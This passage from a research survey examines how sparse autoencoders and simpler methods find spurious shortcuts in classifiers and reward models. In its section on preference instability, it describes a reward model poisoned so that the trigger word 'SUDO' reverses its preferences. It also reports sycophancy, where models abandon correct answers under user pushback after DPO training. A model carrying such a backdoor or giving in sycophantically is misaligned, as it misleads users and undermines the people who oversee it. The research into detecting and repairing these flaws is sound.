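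The sustainability feature is a clear candidate for a shortcut. Three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain why they rejected these responses. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability, so the annotators were apparently rejecting irrelevant advice. But a reward model could learn to penalize any mention of sustainability, even in answers to questions about the environment.

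The refusal feature, by contrast, seems to reflect a real preference, but one that developers don't want their models to learn. In the pairs where it was strongest, one answer refused a toxic request and the other often complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer, apparently because they wanted the content. Movva and colleagues swapped the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the largest values of the feature and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%), and accuracy on the other questions hardly changed.

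### Cues in the benchmark itself

The *UNMASK* protocol's search for surface patterns suggests a reason to be careful with this result. *UNMASK* also applied this search separately to each of the six parts of RewardBench 2. In the safety part, the strongest patterns were refusal phrases. Apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 and a precision of 1.00, so every answer that contained one had the same label, presumably "preferred".

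Swapping the labels taught the reward model to score refusals higher. Refusing a dangerous request is part of what makes an answer safe, but apologising isn't. If the model learned to reward apologetic wording, it could do better on the benchmark without judging safety any better. Scoring answers that apologise but still give the dangerous instructions would test this.

Other parts of the benchmark had other cues. In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, nine of the top ten patterns concerned length and formatting, and they marked the rejected answers. Markdown headers predicted the label in the factuality part, and a teacher-style opening predicted it in the maths part. In the part on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests. That part may have no surface cues, or it may have cues that can't be written as a simple rule.

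*UNMASK* tested no reward model on these patterns, so they are facts about the data, not about any reward model.

### Latents inside a reward model

To find out what a reward model has learned, researchers can train an SAE on its own activations. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, did this with two small Llama reward models, trained on about 102,000 pairs about safety. Their SAE has 16,384 latents and reads the activations three quarters of the way through the network. They ranked the latents by

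$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C},$$

where $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the latent's total activations on the chosen and rejected answers. The constant $C$, the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all latents, keeps rarely active latents from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the top latents for relevance to safety, and Shi and colleagues kept the 32 that got the highest rating.

To test these latents, they used them to score every training pair, reversed the labels of the 5% that most strongly favoured safe behaviour, and trained new reward models. The table compares this with two other ways of choosing which pairs to reverse, using accuracy on an earlier version of RewardBench.

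| Pairs with reversed labels | Safety, 1B model | Chat, 1B model | Safety, 3B model | Chat, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| Random | 92.8% | 84.1% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| Chosen by the reward model's scores | 77.7% | 57.5% | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| Chosen by the latents | 71.8% | 91.3% | 75.1% | 90.5% |

The latents clearly picked out pairs that matter for safety and little else, but using the latents to clean the data helped much less. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised safety accuracy by 1.9 points on the smaller model and 1.6 on the larger.

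The latents that Shi and colleagues discarded may be the most useful ones for finding shortcuts. GPT-4o's rating was meant to filter out patterns that distinguish chosen from rejected answers but have nothing to do with safety, which is close to what a spurious cue means here. Someone looking for shortcuts could run the same procedure and keep the lowest-rated latents, but would still have to test whether the reward depends on them.

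The descriptions also need checking. GPT-4o described the top-ranked latent as responding to content that promotes harmful or discriminatory themes. But the latent's score of +0.59 means it was more active on the *chosen* answers, which were mostly the safer ones. It may instead respond to answers that name a harm in order to reject it.

### Preferences that flip when the wording changes

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts with cases where reward models fail. To produce them, the researchers took pairs of answers that four reward models had ranked correctly and altered the text without changing which answer was better. In one version, GPT-4o reworded the parts of each answer that the score was most sensitive to, until the preference flipped. In another, the researchers added a warning to the better answer ("This response may be harmful or misleading") and a reassurance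 to the worse one. One of the four models had been trained on poisoned data, and adding "SUDO" to the prompt reversed its preferences.

They then trained a small classifier to tell altered pairs from originals by the difference between the two answers' features. For Skywork, a leading reward model, the classifier's accuracy on reworded pairs from HH-RLHF was 94.6% with SAE latents and 50.9% with raw activations. But the classifier may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style instead of the features that make preferences unstable. Rewordings that didn't flip the preference would be a better comparison group than the originals.

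They also tried two repairs. One suppresses the latents that the alterations activate most, and the other learns a correction to the score from all the latents. The table gives accuracy on altered pairs from HH-RLHF.

| Reward model and alteration | Latents suppressed | Learned correction |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Llama), reworded | 29.5% | 20.5% |
| Skywork (Llama), phrases added | 25.2% | 81.3% |
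| Beaver, phrases added | 39.3% | 100.0% |
| Poisoned model, "SUDO" added | 95.1% | 21.3% |

Accuracy without a repair is 0% because the experiment includes only alterations that flipped the preference. Most of these repairs leave accuracy on the altered pairs below the 50% that random guessing would score. Suppressing latents works very well against the trigger word, which makes sense if a few latents respond to it.

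The learned correction's perfect score doesn't prove that it removed the shortcut. In its training pairs, the warning was always on the better answer, so it could reach 100% by rewarding warnings, which would replace one shortcut with its opposite. Testing it on pairs with the same phrase on both answers, or with the warning on the worse one, would show whether this happened.

### A feature that looks like good reasoning

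A latent that is more active on preferred answers is easily labelled too favourably, since a wrong answer can also be well structured and end with a summary. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) gives, as an example of a desirable feature, a latent that is associated with human preference and responds to structured, analytical content. *SparseRM* (2025) describes a preference model built from a few latents, and its top ten for truthfulness include one for concluding or summarising statements.

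In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) investigated this problem in their own method. They collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions from reinforcement learning, labelled them "good" and "bad" reasoning, and trained an SAE on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these solutions. They used the silhouette score to measure how well the two groups separate. It is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. The score was 0.005 with all 16,384 latents and 0.79 with only the latents that best distinguished the groups, arranged on a two-dimensional map.

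These latents may not be reasoning features. They were chosen because they separate the groups, so measuring the separation on the same data is bound to give a high score. The good and bad solutions also differed in simpler ways. A final answer in a box appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones, so a rule that checks only for the box would be right 65% of the time. The median length was 1,211 words for good solutions and 453 for bad ones. A classifier that used only length, the box and whether the reasoning section had been closed reached an AUC of 0.70, and one that used counts of words and phrases reached 0.75 to 0.83.

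Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the latents mostly track whether a solution is complete. They have strong evidence that the latents needn't reflect reasoning, but weaker evidence that the latents track completeness instead. The AUC of 0.70 varied a lot between parts of the data, and the word-counting classifier did about as well after the researchers removed the formatting cues, so it may have relied on something else, such as the type of problem. An SAE trained on ordinary text had no latents that separated the groups well, so the 0.79 depended on training the SAE on these particular solutions.

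Completeness is also somewhat relevant, since an unfinished solution deserves a lower reward. It becomes a shortcut when a reward model gives a complete but wrong solution a high score. Comparing the two kinds of solution at the same length, all with boxed answers, would be a simple test of whether a latent tracks anything else.

### Sycophancy that no single example contains

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users when it shouldn't. A common explanation is that people prefer answers that agree with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked this in three human datasets by having a language model rate how agreeable each answer was. The preferred answer was the more agreeable one more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) and 1.5 in Community Alignment.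 Much of this was harmless, because the user was right. But judging examples one at a time did reveal a possible cause of sycophancy in Chatbot Arena, where the gap was 23.4 points when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. The gap for such claims in Community Alignment was −2.3.

The method failed in a case that Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked versions of OLMo 3, an open language model, 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to each answer with lines like "Are you sure?". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards. The training used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones without using a reward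 model.

The roughly 260,000 training pairs contained almost nothing that looked like sycophancy. In only 11 pairs was a user correcting a fact, typically to ask for a legitimate update. The chosen answers agreed with the user slightly less often (5.9%) than the rejected ones (6.4%). When Fel and colleagues had a language model look for sycophantic answers, it flagged under 1% of the data, and more of the flagged answers were rejected than chosen.

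The cause appears to be which models wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, the chosen answer came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, so that the tiny model's answers were the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. DPO apparently made the trained model behave more like the large model in general, including in ways that the pairs never showed.

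How much this matters depends on the test and the training data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three other sycophancy benchmarks to follow three models through training. Before preference training, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. On a test with up to four increasingly forceful objections, OLMo 3's score rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. Tülu 3 became less sycophantic on this test. Blank and colleagues also found a slight decrease with Tülu 3's original data, but sycophancy more than doubled when they rebuilt that data with answers from the two Qwen models.

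Sparse regression on the OLMo pairs would probably have missed the problem. It would have found whatever distinguishes a large model's writing from a tiny model's, such as accuracy and fluency, and nobody would have read those features as signs of sycophancy. Fel and colleagues took a more direct approach. They calculated a difference-of-means direction for sycophancy that could steer the model's behaviour, then looked at which words in the training data activated it most. The words looked much like those for random directions, and automatic descriptions were mostly about formatting and text boundaries.

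Filtering didn't work well either. Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible, which had almost no effect. Training on about 75,000 random pairs from the two Qwen models was enough to produce the full increase, so there was no small set of bad examples to remove. Fel and colleagues used their own direction to remove 30,000 pairs and got only a small reduction.

Changing the training objective did work. Fel and colleagues applied their reliance penalty to DPO, so that the model's preference for the chosen answer could not depend on the sycophancy direction. Sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO, while the model kept nearly all of the improvement on other benchmarks. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. But it needs a direction to penalise, and Fel and colleagues could calculate one only because Blank and colleagues had already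 noticed the sycophancy by testing the model's behaviour.

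## Does it find shortcuts that nobody suspected, and do simpler methods do as well?

As with sycophancy, researchers behind most of this field's successes knew about the cue before they inspected any features. Examples include the backgrounds in Waterbirds, the gender imbalance in the biographies and the drains in the chest X-rays. Benchmarks built on such datasets test whether a method can recover a known cue. This is easier than discovering an unknown one, because researchers know what to look for and can adjust the settings until it appears.

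Inspecting learned features has led to some real discoveries, such as the comment classifier that let through abuse mentioning Christianity and the image model that detected leopards in pictures of beads. But we can't tell from a list of discoveries how many shortcuts the same search missed. To measure that, someone has to plant a shortcut and hide it from the person searching.

### A test with hidden cues

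In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, as a cue that the network could use as a shortcut. To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network spurious if more than 85% of the predictions switched to the cue's class, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

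They then tested three types of explanation. Heat maps highlight the pixels that affect a prediction. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction.

Heat maps from networks that relied on the tag highlighted it, but so did heat maps from normal networks. Adebayo and colleagues compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlights only the tag, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images. For dog breeds, the simplest heat-map method scored 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for those that did not. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but it detected the blur less reliably. When they tested only other concepts, the results were too similar to distinguish networks that relied on spurious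 signals from normal ones.

The study also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Only some of them knew there might be a spurious cue. The table gives their median ratings, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Normal model, unaware | Normal model, aware | Spurious model, unaware | Spurious model, aware |
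|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the group that knew about possible cues and had TCAV rejected the spurious model. But "ineffective" is slightly too strong a word for the explanations shown to the unaware groups. With heat maps or TCAV, these groups rated the spurious model 3 and the normal model 4, while people who saw only predictions rated both 4. The explanations seem to have made people more suspicious, but not enough to stop them from using the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare explanations of any type when the cue is unknown, and concludes that some may be effective.

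Adebayo and colleagues didn't test a sparse decision layer or any other way of reading learned features, but feature inspection should avoid one of the problems they found. A heat map explains a single image, so it can reveal the tag only if someone happens to choose an image that has one. Sorting a whole dataset by a feature's value brings the tagged images to the top, as long as the dataset contains some.

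Feature inspection might help less with the blur, because a person could easily name the feature after the dogs instead. The ImageNet annotators in the study by Wong and colleagues didn't know the cues beforehand either, but they were asked about objects and surroundings, so they knew what sort of thing to look for. The unaware participants in the 2022 study had to work that out for themselves.

### Sparse autoencoders and ordinary probes

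Sparse autoencoders take a lot of computation to train, so it is fair to ask what they can do that a simpler method can't. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for an advantage in probing. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had made the front page, and recorded the activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. The ordinary probes were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, trained directly on these activations. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents with the largest difference in average activation between the two answers,

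$$\left|\,\bar z_m^{\text{yes}} - \bar z_m^{\text{no}}\,\right|.$$

Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries every available method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. They compared the practitioner's test scores with and without SAE probes among the options. This avoids reporting the best test score from many SAE probes, which would have made SAEs look better than they are.

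With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having SAE probes as an option slightly lowered the average score. SAE probes didn't meaningfully improve results when training data were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. They also didn't beat logistic regression when the researchers flipped some of the training labels at random.

SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the sentences. The researchers suspected that the probes relied on spurious latents, so they had a language model rank the latents by relevance and dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUC by only 0.02 and 0.05 on two tasks, and on a third the probe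 seemed to need all eight of its latents.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a spurious correlation using an SAE, then found that a simpler method also revealed it. The task was to distinguish text by ChatGPT from text by people. A single SAE latent reached an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers checked the data and found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They then ran the ordinary logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it also responded most to punctuation.

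This baseline applies the method of reading a feature's top examples to the probe itself, so it doesn't need a dictionary. The researchers tried it after the SAE had already led them to the answer, which weakens the comparison. Someone who didn't know about the full stops might have ignored a list of punctuation marks, although the latent's examples were no more informative. The cue was also easy to find because it was in the last token, the only one the probes read. Counting the final characters of each text would have been enough to find it.

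Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs have one advantage in principle, because an SAE could list several cues at once. An ordinary probe gives a single score, so its top examples reveal only the strongest cue. If a probe adds 3 points for a full stop and 1 point for a formal tone, nearly all of its highest-scoring tokens will be full stops, and nobody will notice the tone unless they remove the full stops from the data and train a new probe. In another task, an SAE latent for strings of numbers partly identified headlines from the Obama administration, with an AUC of 0.78. The researchers say a baseline might find such cues too, but they don't report trying one on this task.

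### Random baselines and rare features

The usefulness of an SAE's list of cues depends on the quality of its latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the usual tests distinguish learned latents from random ones. It compares ordinary SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B with versions whose latent directions had to stay close to their random starting values. The restricted versions did almost as well. Descriptions of their latents predicted when a latent was active with 87% accuracy, compared with 90% for ordinary SAEs. Probes that used one latent reached 69%, compared with 72%, and the score for editing the model's factual knowledge was 0.73, compared with 0.72.

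However, these directions were not completely random, because training could change them as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. A direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting value, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room to learn real features. The encoder, which determines when a latent is active, could also be trained without this limit.

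A stricter baseline, which froze the directions completely, explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE. Its editing scores were 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the trained SAE. Training therefore helps, but one-latent probes reached 70% in both cases. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the dictionary's size, since some of its 73,728 latents will match almost any concept by chance. A latent that predicts a cue is therefore weak evidence that the network represents the cue as a separate feature. This matters less in a search for shortcuts if someone then tests the cue on the original network.

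Their experiment with artificial data raises a more serious problem for discovery. The data contained 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some much more frequent than others, as in real data. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, a top-$k$ SAE, recovered 43%. All four recovered mainly the most frequent features. Real networks may behave differently, but a shortcut that affects only a few examples could easily have no latent.

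Even when a rare feature has a latent, the latent may not respond consistently. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a latent active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. They trained top-$k$ SAEs on GPT-2 and varied the dictionary size and the number of latents $k$ that could be active at once. For rare latents, active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, the share that stayed active fell from 64.5% at $k = 32$ to 49.7% at $k = 128$. Dictionary size made little difference.

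This happens because only the $k$ highest-ranked latents stay active. Rare latents often rank just above the cutoff, so a small change in the activations can push them below it. In one case, a latent fell from rank 128, the last active place, to rank 155 when the wording changed. Latents closest to the cutoff became inactive 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it.

Reconstruction improved as $k$ increased, so the usual quality measure would not have revealed the problem. The problem also makes $k$ harder to choose, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that allowing too few active latents mixes correlated features. Huang and colleagues added a training term to keep a text's active latents above the cutoff when the text is paraphrased. On new texts, this raised the share of rare latents that stayed active in GPT-2 from 46.7% to 55.5%. It helped slightly on a Qwen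 model but not on Gemma 2 9B.

Some of these changes are correct behaviour. If a latent detects the word "never" and the paraphrase says "at no time", the latent should become inactive, and many shortcuts in text are about wording. An unreliable latent can still be a good lead, because it needs to be active on only some examples to be noticed. However, counting the examples on which it is active will underestimate how common the cue is, and ablating it does nothing on examples where it is already inactive.

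### The argument for reading candidates

Peng and colleagues think SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts than to detecting named ones, so the probing results don't surprise them. An SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations, so there is little reason to expect an SAE probe to outperform an ordinary one. But an ordinary probe can't list concepts that nobody has named. Unreliable latents also do little harm in a search for unknown concepts, they argue, because once researchers have used a latent to find a concept, they can label data for it directly and stop using the latent.

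This is a good answer to the probing results, and checking candidates afterwards removes false leads. But checking can't recover a cue that never became a candidate, and the experiments on rare features suggest there may be many such cues.

The best evidence for the argument comes from Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B, recorded which of its SAE's roughly 65,000 latents were active in each, and looked for pairs of latents that occurred together unusually often. Their measure was normalised pointwise mutual information,

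$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\ln p(i,j)},$$

where $p(i)$ is the share of texts in which latent $i$ is active and $p(i,j)$ is the share in which both are. It is 0 if the latents are independent and 1 if they only ever occur together. To avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the researchers kept only pairs whose descriptions had little in common.

NPMI can detect very small groups. Suppose 5 texts in 1,000 are in Croatian, 20 contain many emojis, and all the Croatian texts are among those 20. The NPMI is then $\ln 50 / \ln 200 \approx 0.74$, which is high. Jiang and colleagues tested this by mixing ten texts with planted combinations, including Croatian with emojis and baseball rules in slang, into 990 ordinary ones. The SAE method recovered the combinations. A language model that read the same texts found them when the texts were shuffled into some orders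 but missed them in others.

Jiang and colleagues also found a correlation that they hadn't planted. In 10,000 training examples for the chat model Tülu 3, latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt occurred together with a latent for "hope" in the answer, because many answers to maths problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". They then gave Tülu 3 new prompts and found that it tended to write this sentence when a problem had several parts and involved a character, even in some coding problems. A comparable Llama model never wrote it.

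This is close to what a search for unsuspected shortcuts should achieve, since the researchers hadn't named the cue in advance and they confirmed that the model had learned it. The language model baseline missed the correlation. But they didn't compare the SAE with a simple count of repeated phrases. A count would probably have ranked this sentence near the top, because it recurs in so many maths answers. The SAE's advantage would be clearer for a cue without fixed wording.

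HypotheSAEs has been compared with simpler methods, though it doesn't examine classifiers. Peng and colleagues report that its hypotheses did better than those from short word sequences, topic models and language model prompting, and that human raters found them more helpful. Several of the researchers making this case for the method also developed it, so an independent comparison would be useful.

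### Starting from errors, words or a language model

Other methods group a model's misclassified examples by similarity, and a person then works out what each group has in common. *UNMASK* describes a related method that clusters all the examples by their activations in a trained network and uses the clusters as groups for retraining. Nobody has to name a cue for the retraining, but someone has to interpret the clusters to find out what they represent.

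Choi and Lim pointed out that methods based on errors find nothing if the data contain no examples on which the shortcut fails. Even with such examples, there may be too few mistakes to learn from. BERT got only about 3% of the CivilComments examples wrong, so *UNMASK* left out one method that gives extra weight to misclassified training examples.

The simplest option for text is word statistics, which usually means ranking each word by how much more often it appears with a label than chance would predict. On CivilComments, the top ten words for toxicity were all insults, which are core features. The list contained none of the eight identity groups that are the known problem in this dataset, while the *UNMASK* pipeline found six. Ranking by association with the label tends to put core features first, because a good core feature predicts the label better than most spurious ones.

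*UNMASK* compared ways of finding cues by using each method's cues to divide the data into balanced groups, then retraining BERT's decision layer on those groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy and its standard deviation over three training runs.

| Source of the cues | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 59.0% ± 1.3 |
| Word statistics | 64.8% ± 6.9 |
| Word statistics, filtered by statistical tests | 68.2% ± 0.9 |
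| Language model proposals | 65.1% ± 4.2 |
| Full *UNMASK* pipeline | 71.8% ± 1.9 |

The statistical tests seem to matter at least as much as the source of the proposals. Word statistics with tests did better than untested suggestions from a language model and used a fraction of the resources. The full pipeline did best in this comparison, but with a different repair method, word statistics reached 69.3% worst-group accuracy and the pipeline reached 66.0%. Worst-group accuracy after a repair therefore doesn't reliably show which method found the right cues.

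SAEs may resemble word statistics more than their use on neural networks suggests. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2025) derives the SAE training objective from a topic model, a statistical method that describes each document as a mixture of themes. On this view, latents are themes in the data, not directions for steering a model. That would explain why SAEs are good at finding topics and styles that word counts miss. It would also mean that finding a latent for a theme is weak evidence that a classifier uses that theme.

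Language models can propose cues that are hard to express as counts of particular words, such as the length of an answer. Their main limitation is that they tend to propose cues that seem plausible, so a model asked for objects that often appear with leopards is unlikely to mention beads. The prompt can also reveal part of the answer, as it did in the chest X-ray audit.

Jiang and colleagues compared using an SAE with using only language models on a related task, describing how one model's answers differ from another's. Using only language models cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences on average. The language models tended to propose broad qualities such as "flawed reasoning", while the SAE's latents picked out specific habits such as asking clarifying questions. The researchers mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast model from 2025, so stronger models may now be more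 reliable.

None of these studies tested all the methods on the same classifier with a hidden cue, so the table below compares what each method needs and what it misses rather than ranking them by success.

| Method | Labels | Named cue | Trained dictionary | Human time | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse decision layer | Class labels | No | No | About 20 features per class | Cues that the penalty removed |
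| SAE latents ranked by effect on the score | None | No | Yes | Reading top latents or checking their descriptions | Rare cues without a latent, and cues in the reconstruction error |
| Top examples of an ordinary probe | Class labels | No | No | One list per class | Weaker cues behind the strongest one |
| Heat maps | None | Needed in practice | No | One image at a time | Cues absent from the chosen images, and diffuse cues such as blur |
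| TCAV | Examples of each concept | Yes | No | Collecting the examples | Concepts that nobody thought to test |
| Clustering errors | Class labels | No | No | Interpreting each cluster | Cues that cause no mistakes on the available data |
| Word statistics | Class labels | No | No | Reading one list | Cues without fixed wording, and whether the model uses a cue |
| Language model proposals | Class labels to test them | No | No | Checking the proposals | Cues that seem implausible to the language model |
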